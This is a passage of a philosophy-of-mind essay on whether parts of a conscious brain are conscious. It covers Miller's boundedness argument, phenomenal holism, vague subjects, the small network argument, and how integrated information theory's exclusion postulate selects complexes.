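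It starts from two conditions for being a subject. The subject's experiences must be unified with each other, and they must not be unified with any experience outside the set. Miller calls the second condition boundedness. Without it, a portion of a subject's experiences could count as a whole subject. If a woman has a headache while hearing music and feeling hungry, the headache and the music are unified, but they seem to be only a portion of her mind, because the whole subject also includes the hunger.

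Now take three experiences:

- A: a headache
- B: the hum of a fridge
- C: the smell of coffee

Suppose one subject, ABC, has a headache (A), an experience of a hum (B) and an experience of a smell (C), and a smaller subject, AB, has the same token headache and hum experience but not the smell experience. ABC is a subject only if A and B are both unified with C, but AB is a subject only if neither is, since C is outside that set. The headache would then be both unified and not unified with the smell experience, which is a contradiction.

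The argument does not require one subject to be inside the other. If two subjects share an experience X, and only one of them has an experience Y, then X must be unified with Y because both belong to that subject, and must also not be unified with Y because Y lies outside the other subject. This is a contradiction, so on this definition two subjects either have exactly the same experiences or share none.

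If two subjects have exactly the same experiences, there is no contradiction. This matters for the brain minus N. Suppose N makes no difference to what the woman feels, and the whole brain and the brain minus N share their experiences. Then there is one set of experiences and, on the bundle view, one subject, even though billions of overlapping collections of neurons are equally good candidates for its physical basis. In the blog post *Composite Subjectivity and Functional Structure*, Roelofs describes cases in which a whole gets its consciousness entirely from one of its parts. Roelofs counts the whole and the part as two subjects sharing one stream of consciousness, so that the consciousness of one is nothing in addition to that of the other. A bundle theorist can agree that there is one stream but say there is also only one subject.

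This is probably the best way for a physicalist to make the large-part claim less alarming, but it works only if the missing neurons make no difference to experience. If we leave out more and more neurons, we eventually get a part that has the headache but not the smell, and Miller's contradiction arises if that part and the woman share the headache. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that a conscious hemisphere shares some of the woman's experiences than to the claim that her brain minus one neuron is conscious.

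The contradiction also requires the two subjects to have the same token experiences. Miller assumes they do, and says in a footnote that one subject could not be part of another without sharing token experiences with it. But suppose the woman's left hemisphere has a headache and a hum of its own, which feel just like hers. Then the hemisphere's headache can be unified only with the hemisphere's hum, while hers is unified with her hum and her smell of coffee, without contradiction. Mørch accepts this description for twins joined at the brain, who on Mørch's view could at most have separate copies of the same experiences.

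So the argument doesn't show that a conscious brain has no conscious parts. Mørch draws that conclusion, but it needs the further premise that a part's experiences would be the same tokens as the whole's. Someone who thinks a headache is a pattern of neural firing has reason to accept this premise, since a single pattern occurs in both the whole brain and the hemisphere that contains it. Someone who thinks experiences are distinct from neural activity can say that the firing produces two headaches, though it would be odd for nature to work this way.

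### Four ways out

Miller's solution is to make unity relative to subjects. The headache is unified with the smell for ABC but not for AB. This is no more contradictory than a village being close for a driver but not for a walker. It also fits how we ordinarily think about unity. AB does not have the smell, so there is nothing it is like for AB to have the two together. Miller adds that the solution works whether minds are built up from smaller ones or derived from a larger one.

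Mørch replies that relativizing unity to subjects presupposes the substantive view. On the bundle view, we have to know which experiences are unified before we can say which subjects there are. If we also have to know which subject we mean before we can say which experiences are unified, the account is circular. Miller speculates in a footnote that the solution would not be open to someone like the philosopher Galen Strawson, who identifies subjects with their experiences. I think Mørch is right about the bundle view, so relativizing unity is not a solution independent of the substantive view.

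Another option is to posit two kinds of unity, one that joins all three experiences into ABC and another that joins only the headache and the hum into AB. Mørch answers that we are acquainted with only one kind of unity, the kind that joins all of a person's experiences at a time, and that we imagine other people's experiences as joined in the same way. Nobody can form a positive idea of a second kind. If it were exactly like the first, it would be the first, since it would hold between the same two experiences. This answer seems decisive or nearly so, because the headache and the hum both belong to the woman, and she should be able to notice if a second felt relation joined them.

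A third option is to drop the "nothing else" condition, so that any set of experiences unified with each other is a subject, whatever else they are unified with. Mørch attributes this view to Roelofs's 2019 book. It removes the contradiction, because AB can be a subject even if it is unified with the smell. But three unified experiences then make up seven subjects: ABC, the three pairs, and each experience alone. In general, *n* unified experiences make up 2ⁿ − 1 subjects, so a person with thirty experiences at once would contain more than a billion.

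Mørch concedes that rejecting the view because it multiplies subjects would beg the question, since the dispute is about whether subjects can overlap. Roelofs softens the result by saying that most of these sets are subjects only in the minimal sense of having a point of view. They are not persons and need not have a coherent psychology.

Mørch's objection appeals to what we can conceive. It seems inconceivable that a set of experiences could be unified and cut off from all others without a subject who has them. But if the set is unified and part of a larger one, as the visual part of the woman's experience is, we can easily conceive of there being no subject that has just those experiences. Mørch takes this as strong evidence that both conditions belong in the definition.

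This evidence suggests only that the two conditions together are enough for a subject, not that a subject must meet both. Nobody can conceive of an elephant that isn't an animal, but it doesn't follow that only elephants are animals. The view has a different problem, because it counts too many things as conscious parts. If every subset of the woman's experiences is a subject, then calling the headache and the hum a subject adds nothing to the fact that she has both of them together. These subjects also don't have to match parts of the brain. Her hunger and one of the sounds she hears would make up a subject even if no region of her brain were responsible for just those two experiences. So the view is consistent, but it doesn't tell us whether her left hemisphere has a point of view in the sense that made the question interesting.

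The last option is to return to the substantive view, on which subjects are distinct from their experiences. Mørch objects, following Hume, that when we look inward we find experiences and never a further thing that has them. Followers of Kant reply that we must posit a subject to explain why a person's experiences are unified, but the bundle view explains this with the unity relation alone. Mørch also objects that the substantive view is less parsimonious, because it adds subjects as an extra kind of thing, and overlapping subjects would add more instances of that kind.

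These are good objections to souls, but they have much less force if the subject is a brain. Roelofs notes that on some views subjects are physical things such as organisms or organs, whose parts are sections of them. This is a version of the substantive view, since a brain is distinct from its experiences, but a physicalist already believes in brains. The neurons of the left hemisphere also exist whether or not we call the hemisphere a subject. Hume's observation is also irrelevant, because nobody expects to find a brain by introspection.

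On this version, the headache could be unified with the smell of coffee, and the left hemisphere could have the headache without the smell. The "nothing else" condition would describe a complete field of experience rather than what it takes to be a subject. So the contradiction is an obstacle for someone who holds both that subjects are bounded bundles and that parts share experiences with wholes. Physicalists who say that the brain is what feels pain are not committed to the claim that subjects are bounded bundles.

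### Whether an experience can survive a change of context

An older argument against sharing does not depend on defining subjects as bundles. Basile (2010), in *It Must be True*, takes it from the psychologist and philosopher William James and uses it against panpsychists who think that one experience could belong to both a neuron and a human being. Its first premise, phenomenal essentialism, is that an experience is nothing over and above how it feels. Its second, phenomenal holism, is that how an experience feels depends on the other experiences that occur alongside it. Basile suggests that coffee tastes different in Naples than in Edinburgh because the sights, sounds and smells are different.

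Suppose that the woman's whole brain and her left hemisphere share a headache, but that only the whole brain has the smell of coffee. By essentialism, the headache is identical both to the headache as the hemisphere feels it and to the headache as the whole brain feels it. By holism, the headache feels different to each of them. So the headache is not identical to itself, which is absurd. James responded by giving up the ordinary logic of identity as a guide to experience. Basile thinks it more reasonable to give up the claim that two subjects can share an experience.

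Basile admits that holism is less obvious than it first appears. Wine plausibly tastes better in pleasant surroundings, but it is hard to believe that the red of a book cover would look different if no music were playing. Dainton (2010), in *Phenomenal Holism*, discusses experiments in which one sense affects another, as when sounds change how crisp a potato chip seems. He thinks such results support a form of holism, but not the strong form on which the character of every part depends on the whole. Cases in which the arrangement of a figure changes how its elements look establish the strong form for at most some parts of some experiences. Dainton sees a more promising argument for a general holism in the mere fact that experiences are unified, so the doctrine is not refuted.

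The potato-chip results can also be explained without holism. The sound may cause the brain to produce a different experience of crispness, just as a drug might. This would not show that the character of an experience, once produced, depends on what else the subject is feeling.

Roelofs thinks Basile's argument fails even if holism is true of all experiences. According to holism, the character of an experience depends on which experiences it is unified with, but Basile needs it to depend on which experiences its subject has. If the headache is unified with the smell of coffee, the smell affects how the headache feels, but the headache feels that way to every subject that has it, including a hemisphere that does not have the smell. Mørch reports that Goff and Roelofs's *In defence of phenomenal sharing* makes the same point.

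The philosopher Sam Coleman makes a similar argument. He imagines one subject who experiences only red and another who experiences only blue, and argues that a subject composed of the two could not experience red to the exclusion of everything else and also blue to the exclusion of everything else. Roelofs replies, much as before, that "to the exclusion of" could mean two things. It could mean merely that the first subject has no experience of blue. That doesn't prevent the composite subject from experiencing both colors, just as a house that contains asbestos may have rooms without any. Or it could mean that the red feels as though there were nothing else, but a holist has no reason to think that it still feels like this once it is unified with the blue.

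Roelofs's reply to Basile is good, but anyone who relies on it must accept the strange consequence that the hemisphere would have a headache whose character reflects a smell the hemisphere does not experience. It is fair to ask what such a headache could be like.

Roelofs suggests that a subject might have an experience that feels like one side of something larger, with a further side that the subject does not have. Roelofs compares this to seeing a coffee cup from the front. We see the front as the front of something that also has a back, so the back is in some way present to us although we cannot see it. Roelofs also mentions seeing anger in someone's face, where we are aware of a feeling without having it. One might object that the woman has both the headache and the smell, so her headache can't include a sense that the smell is missing. Roelofs answers that the headache would include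 only a sense that the smell is not given through the headache itself. Similarly, if we see the front of a cup directly and its back in a mirror, the front still looks like the front of something with another side.

The comparison makes sharing easier to imagine, but it isn't evidence that any hemisphere feels this way. It is also unclear how much of ordinary experience is like this. A headache doesn't obviously suggest the smell of coffee in the way that the front of a cup suggests its back. If it doesn't, then either unified experiences influence one another less than holists believe, and Basile's argument loses a premise, or the influence is too slight to notice, and a hemisphere that shared the headache would hardly notice it either.

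## How small a conscious part could be

If the woman's brain without neuron N is conscious, we can ask whether that part minus one of its own neurons is also conscious, and so on until only one neuron remains. The copy in the vat also shrinks at each step, and by the end the computer stands in for nearly the whole brain, but the question is always about the remaining neurons.

We can't show that a single neuron is conscious by arguing that the whole brain is conscious and that removing one neuron never makes the difference. The same reasoning would show that a single grain of sand is a heap, because taking one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap. It is hard to say exactly where this reasoning goes wrong. The order of removal matters too. Someone who started with the hub of the global workspace would destroy the workspace early, while someone who started with neurons that only control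 the left foot could remove a great many before destroying it. So even if consciousness stopped at an exact point in every series of removals, the number of neurons left at that point could differ between series.

### Four verdicts

Schwitzgebel and Nelson set out the possible verdicts on gradual series. Their own examples run upwards, as when an embryo grows into a newborn child, but the options are the same for a shrinking brain:

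1. Every part in the series is conscious, down to the single neuron.
2. Nothing in the series is conscious, including the whole brain.
3. Consciousness stops suddenly, with the loss of one particular neuron.
4. Consciousness does not stop suddenly, and some parts in the middle are in-between cases.

The first verdict suits only the most thoroughgoing panpsychists, such as Roelofs, who counts anything made of conscious matter as conscious. Panpsychists who think particles and people are conscious but rocks are not still have to explain how consciousness disappears between a brain and a clump of cells. The second verdict suits people who think nothing is ever conscious, and it implies that the woman has no headache.

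*Single-Neuron Theory of Consciousness* makes the unusual proposal that what seems to be one mind is really many, each belonging to a different neuron. Only individual neurons would then be conscious, not the brain as a whole. This theory at least draws the line at a natural place, since a cell is a more obvious unit than a group of, say, 40 million cells.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue mainly against the third verdict. It would be surprising if one genus of lizards were definitely conscious and another, only the tiniest bit less sophisticated, definitely were not. Outside quantum physics, even abrupt changes in nature, such as water freezing or a beam snapping, have intermediate stages when we look closely. Anyone who defends a sharp cutoff must also hold that no gradual series of any kind contains an in-between stage. Schwitzgebel and Nelson know of no published argument for this from anyone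 who thinks consciousness depends on how bodies and brains are built.

The defender could reply that the woman's experience might become poorer as the part shrinks, so that removing the last neuron ends only a faint experience. That is easier to believe than the idea that one cell separates a full human mental life from nothing. But it doesn't explain why the faint experience depends on that neuron and not on the one before it.

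### Numbers of subjects that are not whole

The in-between cases in the fourth verdict could be of two kinds. A part would be indeterminate if there were no fact about whether it is conscious, as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. It would be intermediate if it were in fact partway between conscious and not conscious.

To illustrate intermediacy, Schwitzgebel and Nelson suppose that a workspace of size 1000 makes up no conscious subject, a workspace of size 2000 makes up exactly one, and every size in between is definitely partway. We could then give a workspace of size 1500 a number between 0 and 1, though not necessarily one half, because the number might not rise in proportion to size. They admit that it isn't obvious what would make a system 0.8 of a subject rather than some other fraction. They argue only that some cases must be either indeterminate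 or best described by something other than a whole number.

Similar cases arise between one subject and several. Roelofs imagines joining two conscious brains, one neural connection at a time, until they form a single subject. If no one connection turns two subjects into one, then at some stage there is neither definitely one subject nor definitely two. Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine an AI system made up of an orbiting computer and 200 robots on the planet below. The system might be one subject if its parts are densely connected, or 201 if they are sparsely connected. Describing a case halfway between as "101 subjects" would wrongly suggest that it resembles 101 ordinary people.

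They also describe two ways in which experiences could overlap. In one, two alien brains each have a million experiences of their own and share only the faint sound of a distant motor. These seem to be two subjects. In the other, the brains share a million experiences and differ only in that one has a green dot at the edge of vision and the other a red dot. This seems to be one very slightly disunified subject. If the first pair slowly turned into the second, some cases in the middle would not clearly be either.

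Such cases are possible only if phenomenal unity is not always transitive, so that the sound can be unified with an experience in each brain without those two experiences being unified with each other. Most philosophers assume that unity is always transitive. If it isn't, we could still count two fields of experience, just as the numbers from 1 to 999,999 and the numbers from 2 to 1,000,000 are two sets. But Schwitzgebel and Nelson think it would be wrong to call each field a subject when the two differ only by a dot.

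The main objection is that in-between subjects are inconceivable. It relies on the same thought as Segal's point that even a dim experience is an experience. If the man with the cake and the tea lost everything but his childhood memory, and that memory then faded to a vague glow, there would seem to be no stage at which he was half conscious.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that the objection rests on a contradictory demand, that we imagine the definite thing it is like to be a being for which, by definition, there is no such definite thing. Similarly, nobody can imagine two partly unified experiences in one unified act of imagination. A creature with partly unified experiences might be able to imagine them in a partly unified way. Humans can't, but they also can't imagine what a bat experiences when it echolocates.

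This reply shows that failing to imagine in-between cases is poor evidence against them, but it doesn't show that there are any. The case for them rests on the physical basis of consciousness varying gradually, so it is only as strong as the assumption that consciousness follows that basis closely. Schwitzgebel and Nelson acknowledge that if phenomenal unity is a fundamental feature of reality, and fundamental features can't be vague, then unity can't be vague either. That argument counts against indeterminate unity but not against unity that comes in definite degrees, and physicalists can avoid it by denying that unity is fundamental.

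If the fourth verdict is right, there is no exact minimum size for a conscious part of the woman's brain, and so no exact number of conscious parts. The large-part claim would still be definitely true, because the brain minus N would be far from the borderline cases.

### Where the main theories stop

Where the blurred region lies depends on what consciousness requires. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the neural version of global workspace theory, start from the fact that most brain processing is not conscious. People recognise faces and keep their balance without being aware of how they do it. Only a small amount of information becomes available to talk about, hold in mind, combine with other thoughts and use to solve problems. On their theory, a specific circuit of neurons evolved to share this information.

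A part of the brain would therefore need both this circuit and enough of the specialised systems that receive its output. Losing a few scattered neurons would make no difference, as Mørch observed, but a part that lost the circuit would stop qualifying. If it lost the receiving systems one by one, it would be less clear whether it still qualified. Schwitzgebel and Nelson ask whether information has to reach 85 per cent of these systems to count as globally available, or whether 51.578103 per cent would be enough. They also imagine receiving systems in two clusters, where some information reaches both and some reaches only one.

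The word "global" causes another problem. *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, by Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, discusses St. Jules's earlier point that a group of neurons could broadcast information to all its own members without reaching the rest of the brain. If broadcasting to every part of a system is enough for consciousness, it is unclear why this group would not be conscious. A theorist could insist that the information must reach the whole brain, but that would be a version of Sider's maximal view.

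Recurrent processing theory, associated with the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, ties consciousness to feedback, in which neurons send signals back to the neurons that drive them. As Doerig, Schurger and Herzog describe the theory in *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness* (2020), visual consciousness arises in the primary visual cortex when feedback begins. Brains contain feedback loops of all sizes, from loops between distant regions to loops between neighbouring cells. If any loop is enough, every part that contains one would qualify, even a pair of neurons that excite each other. Something close to the all-sizes claim would then be true, at least down to pairs of cells.

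Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious only if its subject represents itself as being in that state. A woman consciously sees red if she has a representation of red and also represents herself as seeing it. A part of her brain would also need both representations to see red consciously. Some versions place the second representation in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. On those versions, a part's size is a poor guide to whether it meets the condition, because the entire back half of the brain might fail while a much smaller part, made up of some visual cortex and the prefrontal neurons that monitor it, might succeed.

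How small such a part could be depends on what counts as representing oneself. Doerig and colleagues point out that if a simple two-stage computation is enough, any two-stage computer program is conscious. If the second stage has to be the kind of thought humans have, tiny parts are excluded, but the theory then needs an account of which other systems have such thoughts.

### Networks of a few neurons

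This is one instance of a general problem. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, claim that for each of the current models of consciousness there is a very small network that meets the stated condition but that hardly anyone would call conscious. They give these examples:

| Proposed basis of consciousness | Small network that has it |
|---|---|
| Feedback | Two neurons connected to each other |
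| Synchronised firing | Three connected neurons firing together |
| Competition that one neuron wins | Three competing neurons, three input neurons and possibly one regulating neuron |
| A loop between perception and action | A thermostat, modelled as a sensor neuron and an output neuron |
| Complexity | Nine neurons in three weakly linked clusters |

The nine-neuron network is a reply to an early theory by Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman, which required a tightly connected cluster with many possible internal states for consciousness. In each cluster of three, the neurons settle one binary digit after another by majority vote. They take 100 milliseconds over the first digit and half as long over each one after that, so they can agree on any number of digits in less than 200 milliseconds. Real neurons could not keep halving their voting time, so the example is better evidence about the theory's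 definition of complexity than about actual cells.

Herzog and colleagues also consider whether adding another requirement for consciousness would exclude very small networks. Requiring attention would not exclude them, because a few extra neurons can supply an input that works like attention. Requiring cognition would not help either, since a pocket calculator finds the square root of 2 better than most people, presumably without being conscious. Requiring a larger network has a similar problem, because there is no obvious reason to think that a row of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its immediate neighbours, is more capable of consciousness than a row of three. They conclude that feedback, attention and complexity are probably necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, and that theorists have to find what is missing.

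The argument relies on the intuition that two neurons are not conscious, which a theorist can reject. According to Herzog and colleagues, Lamme accepts that small networks have an almost vanishing degree of consciousness. Tononi's integrated information theory also attributes consciousness to very simple systems. According to *A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, he replied to critics that common-sense intuition is often wrong.

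But if small networks are conscious, larger ones become harder to understand. Herzog and colleagues ask what would happen if someone connected two conscious networks of three neurons each. The two minds might merge, remain separate, or be replaced by the minds of new combinations of neurons. If every loop or synchronised group has its own mind, a brain has as many minds as it has loops or groups.

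Doerig and colleagues made the argument one of four criteria, which they applied to thirteen theories of consciousness. They added a "large network" version. If networks of fewer than ten neurons can be conscious, a human brain may contain billions of conscious subsystems. The theorist must then either deny that a person has a single consciousness or give a principled reason why only one of the subsystems is conscious. This problem depends both on the networks being conscious in isolation and on the premise that duplicates are alike in consciousness. A theorist who adopts a maximal view can reject that premise, accepting conscious pairs of neurons in a dish but denying that there are any in the woman's head.

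They also see a dilemma for attempts to fix the theories. A precise mechanism is usually simple enough for a tiny network to have it. A vague one, such as "thought" or "modelling attention", excludes tiny networks but does not determine which non-human systems are conscious. The same dilemma applies to parts of brains, since a precise theory tends to imply that there are conscious parts almost everywhere, while a vague one does not settle whether a lump of a million neurons is conscious.

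Experiments on consciousness provide little evidence about how small a conscious part could be. They compare cases in which someone sees a stimulus with cases in which the same stimulus goes unnoticed, and a two-neuron network can't report whether it noticed anything. *Consciousness in the Brain*, a 2026 review, concludes that current evidence establishes no threshold for consciousness in number of neurons, brain size or computational complexity.

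Naccache (2020) replied that the workspace theory can answer the small network argument, and his later article with Dehaene suggests one way. If a workspace must make information available for speech, memory, reasoning and whatever problem comes up, a handful of neurons doesn't have one, even if its wiring looks right. *Consciousness*, a 2023 paper that takes up the criteria of Doerig and colleagues, dismisses added conditions about size or complexity as arbitrary "curve-fitting". That objection seems fair against a minimum number of neurons, but it is less fair here because the workspace theory was about flexible availability from the start. Availability comes in degrees, though, so this answer excludes tiny networks without giving an exact point at which parts stop being conscious.

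In their *Response to commentaries on 'hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness'*, Doerig and colleagues found general agreement on only one of their criteria, that a theory must explain the difference between conscious and unconscious cases. The others remained controversial.

Fischer and colleagues make a distinction that weakens the small network argument against much of neuroscience. A theory of the neural correlates of consciousness identifies what reliably accompanies people's reports of experience, while an explanatory theory describes what consciousness is, wherever it occurs. If a certain sort of feedback accompanies people's reports of seeing, it doesn't follow that everything with feedback sees. The argument therefore works against explanatory theories, which many scientists may not have meant to offer. If they didn't, their findings provide little support for the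 idea that pairs of neurons or lumps of cortex are conscious. The case for the brain minus N does not depend on such findings.

### Looking for the edges of a system

Fekete, van Leeuwen and Edelman (2016), in *System, Subsystem, Hive*, raise the problem for any theory that measures how conscious a system is. A measure that gives the woman's brain a high reading will probably also give one to many of the brain's parts. They call this the system/subsystem problem. The measure may also give a high reading to the brain combined with something irrelevant, such as a body part that contributes nothing to experience, and to a whole group of people. They reject as unparsimonious the idea that all these things are conscious, and say that all our data point to single, indivisible minds. But those data consist largely of what whole people say and do, and a part that cannot report its own experience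 could not have contributed to them.

One response is to search for "hot spots" by applying the measure to every subset of the system's elements and finding the subset with the highest reading. In a normal brain, the peak might cover most of both hemispheres. If cutting the connections between them produced two separate peaks, that would be evidence of two minds. Researchers could also test whether the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contributes to consciousness, by checking whether including it raises the reading.

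The number of subsets doubles with each added element, so even 300 recording sites would give about 2 × 10^90 subsets to check. Fekete and colleagues have a more basic worry, that searching for the subset with the highest score is ad hoc. Nobody can check a measure of consciousness directly against another mind, so there is little reason to trust its peaks in unfamiliar cases. The system with the highest score also need not be the only conscious one. If the whole brain scores 100 and the brain minus N scores 99.9, the search picks the whole brain, but that is no reason to think the brain minus N has no experience at all.

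They therefore propose that consciousness must depend on what they call a systemic property, which belongs to whole systems and not to their parts. To find out whether a property is systemic, we divide the system into two pieces, A and B, and work out the property for each piece operating on its own. Roughly, for a measure M, the pieces belong to one system if:

M(A) + M(B) ≠ M(A and B together)

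If this holds for every way of dividing the system, every piece makes a difference to the whole. The property is systemic if the whole is also not a piece of some larger system in the same sense. Adding an irrelevant body part would leave the reading unchanged, so that part would not belong to the system.

Working out how a part operates on its own requires care. Switching off the brain stem would be catastrophic, but that might show only that it keeps the rest of the brain working, not that it takes part in experience. Fekete and colleagues also discuss whether a swarm of bees could have a mind. To divide the swarm without depriving the remaining bees of their usual stimulation, they imagine replacing the other bees with holograms of recorded dances. The holograms provide the same kind of input but do not react to anything, so the interaction stops.

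The proposal clearly explains when elements belong together, but it does not show that the parts of a system feel nothing. Suppose that M is 100 for the woman's whole brain, 99.9 for the brain minus N on its own, and 0 for N. The values for the two pieces add up to less than 100, so N belongs to the system. But the brain minus N still has an M of 99.9 when considered alone, so to conclude that it isn't conscious while N is in place, we need the extra rule that only whole systems count, which is the maximal view again. Fekete and colleagues call systemic properties "intrinsic" only in the sense that they don't depend on an observer's interpretation. Being the tallest person in a room doesn't depend on interpretation either, but it does depend on who else is in the room.

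They also argue that integrated information theory falls between treating consciousness as a systemic property and searching for hot spots, because its measure applies to a system in its momentary state. As far as anyone has shown, the conscious region it identifies could therefore shift from one moment to the next.

### What a cluster of neurons lacks

Fischer and colleagues offer a different reason to doubt that small parts are conscious, which applies whether or not the parts belong to a larger system. It relies on functionalism, the view that what makes something a particular mental state is its role in relation to the senses, other mental states and behaviour. Pain, for example, is roughly the state that injury causes and that makes an animal attend to the injury and try to avoid more of it. On this view, a cluster of neurons is conscious only if its states have the right roles, no matter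 how many cells it contains or how complex its processing is.

A fruit fly has about 200,000 neurons, and a human brain has more than 400,000 times as many. One might infer that if fruit flies are conscious, a human brain contains several hundred thousand conscious subsystems of similar size. Fischer and colleagues discuss a related suggestion by Carl Shulman, who thinks that human brains contain many subsystems at least as complex as an insect's brain. They object that nothing suggests these subsystems are organised like an insect's brain. Evolution shaped the fly's brain to keep a fly alive by turning what it senses into what it does, whereas it shaped each region of a human brain to contribute to what the whole person does. A group of cells that helps recognise edges is therefore very unlikely to be organised like a fly's brain.

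They also doubt that a brain runs thousands of simultaneous copies of the functions that consciousness or pleasure and pain may require. Selective attention, planning and avoiding harm seem to combine information from many sources, and some may involve a bottleneck. Extra neurons could instead allow finer discrimination, add categories or distribute the results more widely. Even if a brain did run many copies of each function, each subsystem would still need copies that fit together in the right way.

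The signals that a cluster exchanges with its neighbours could count as its inputs and outputs, but to be conscious on a functionalist view it would also need states that play the right roles. The woman's brain would presumably still be conscious in a vat if a computer took the place of her eyes and hands, and perhaps a cluster's neighbours take the place of its eyes and hands in the same way. But the brain in the vat has states that play the role of pain once the computer provides suitable signals, and we have no reason to think that an arbitrary cluster has states that would play that role with any signals. A more permissive functionalist might accept simpler roles, but would then face the small network argument.

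The functionalist objection is much stronger than an appeal to intuition because it identifies what a small part is missing. But it rules out far less than Fischer and colleagues' general conclusion might suggest. The brain minus N has nearly all of the woman's links to her senses and muscles, and its states interact almost exactly as hers do. So if functional roles are what matter, they count in favour of the brain minus N being conscious, even though they count against a cluster of 200,000 neurons. A hemisphere lies in between. It receives sensory signals and controls one side of the body, so a functionalist can't dismiss it as easily as a cluster, but it may lack some of the abilities of a whole brain.

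## How integrated information theory picks one system among many

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, gives a conscious system exact borders. A list of functional roles doesn't, though it can show what a cluster of neurons lacks. IIT's supporters have worked out a procedure that scores every set of neurons and allows at most one of any two overlapping sets to be conscious. This is a detailed version of the maximal view that Sider defends.

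Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) set out the current version of the theory in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They start from five axioms, properties that they think every conceivable experience has: it exists for the one who has it, and it is specific, unified, definite and structured. For each axiom they propose a postulate, a matching condition that a physical system must meet to have an experience. They hold that to exist physically is to affect things and be affected, so all the postulates concern causes and effects.

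Integrated information theory's exclusion axiom, which holds that experience is definite, matters most to whether the parts of a conscious system are themselves conscious. It means that an experience contains what it contains, neither less nor more. Someone who wakes up and looks at her bedroom sees the whole scene in front of her, not just its left side, and not the wall behind her head.

### How to calculate φs

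The calculation starts with a set of units and a table of probabilities. A unit is anything with at least two states that can affect other units and respond to them, such as a neuron that is either firing or silent. For each state the units could be in now, the table gives the probability of each state they could be in next. An investigator would fill in the table by putting the units into each state in turn and recording what followed, because just watching them would reveal only correlations. To score a smaller set, the investigator holds all the units outside it fixed in their present states.

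One of the networks that Albantakis and colleagues analyse is simple enough to score by hand. Six units, A to F, form a ring, and each copies the last state of the unit before it with a probability of about 0.982. At the moment A is on and the others are off. The most likely next state is that B is on and the others are off, and its probability is 0.982⁶, or about 0.897. If the present state made no difference, each of the 64 possible states would have a probability of 1/64. The theory combines these figures into a quantity called intrinsic information:

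0.897 × log₂(0.897 ÷ 1/64) ≈ 5.2

The logarithm measures how much the present state raises the probability of the next one above chance. The factor in front of it lowers the result if the system could easily go into other states. The state with the highest result is the one the system "specifies" as its effect. A similar calculation, run backwards in time, gives the state the system specifies as its cause.

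It remains to find out whether the six units do this as one system. Suppose an investigator cuts the ring into two halves, A–B–C and D–E–F, and replaces every signal that would cross the cut with random noise. Two links break, from C to D and from F to A, so D and A now have only an even chance of reaching the specified state. The probability of the whole state falls to 0.982⁴ × 0.5², or about 0.2325. The integrated information across this cut is:

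0.897 × log₂(0.897 ÷ 0.2325) ≈ 1.75

Albantakis and colleagues give 1.74 for the ring. In general, if s is the present state, s′ is the effect state and p_θ is the probability after a cut θ, then:

φₑ(θ) = p(s′|s) × log₂[p(s′|s) ÷ p_θ(s′|s)]

A matching formula gives the result for the cause state. The theory uses the smaller of the two results because a system must both affect itself and respond to itself.

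A system's score is the loss caused by cutting it at its weakest point. Comparing losses directly would favor cuts that sever few connections, such as cutting off a single unit, because they usually cause little loss. Albantakis and colleagues therefore divide each loss by the greatest loss that a cut of that shape could cause, and they choose the cut with the lowest ratio. The loss at that cut, before division, is the system integrated information, φs.

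A cut can also sever connections in one direction only. If a unit receives signals from the rest of a system but sends none back, cutting its outputs to the system changes nothing, so the system's φs is zero. A network in which signals only flow forward therefore has a φs of zero, however sophisticated its behaviour. Albantakis and colleagues describe three small networks that count coins in the same way. Two have a φs of 2, and the third has a φs of 0 because its signals only flow forward. On this theory, unlike functionalism, what a system does is never enough to determine whether it is conscious.

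### The search for complexes

Many overlapping sets of neurons in a brain would have a φs above zero. The exclusion postulate is the rule for choosing among them. Let U₁ be all the units under consideration. The search then runs as follows:

Sₖ = argmax φs(S), over all sets S contained in Uₖ

Uₖ₊₁ = Uₖ − Sₖ

The procedure is to find the set of units with the highest φs, discard every set that shares a unit with it, and repeat with the remaining units. The sets found this way are called complexes, and according to the theory they are the only conscious things among these units.

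Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *System Integrated Information*, work through a network of eight units. Units A to E form a ring, with strong links around it and weaker links across it. Unit F acts mainly on itself. Units G and H act mainly on each other, but so noisily that they have little influence. Eight units make up 255 possible sets, and the search takes three rounds:

| Round | Sets left to compare | Set with the highest φs | φs |
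|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 255 | F alone | 0.49 |
| 2 | 127 | A, B, C, D and E | 0.12 |
| 3 | 3 | G and H | 0.06 |

The ring is selected in the second round only when it is complete. If we start with A and add the ring's other units one by one, the intrinsic information rises each time, but φs stays low because a cut through the newest unit's inputs severs none of the strong links. Adding E closes the ring and removes this weak point, while adding G or H creates a new one. The ring therefore excludes smaller sets such as C, D and E, larger ones such as the ring with G, and sets that partly overlap it, such as A, B and H.

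A single unit can have the highest φs, as F shows. Albantakis and colleagues also describe a network of three units in which one pair has a φs of 0.17, all three together have 0.13, and one member of the pair alone has 0.06. The theory therefore counts the pair as conscious, but not the single unit or the whole network, even though the whole network is the largest candidate.

φs determines which systems are conscious but not how conscious they are. For that the theory uses another quantity, Φ, which adds up the integrated information of all the causes and effects that the subsets of a complex specify, together with the relations among them. The two quantities can come apart. The two coin-counting networks with a φs of 2 have Φ values of 21.01 and 3.64. So a system with a sparse experience could exclude an overlapping system that would have had a much richer one, merely because its weakest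 link is slightly stronger. This is an odd result for a theory that is supposed to favour whatever exists to the highest degree.

### What follows for the parts of a brain

There are far too many sets and cuts to run this search on a real brain, so the theorists base their claims about brains on anatomy and the behaviour of small models. Albantakis and colleagues think the set with the highest φs in a human brain, the "main complex", lies mainly in the posterior cortex, at the back of the brain's outer layer, where specialised neurons form dense lattices. They accept that the whole brain is integrated too, but expect it to have a lower φs.

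If integrated information theory is right, the woman's headache belongs to the main complex, not to her whole brain or to her brain minus N. Suppose N is one of the complex's neurons. The main complex minus N might score almost as high, but it feels nothing, because it overlaps with something that scores higher. For the same reason, N feels nothing while it is part of the complex, and any large part of the brain that contains the complex or cuts across it also feels nothing.

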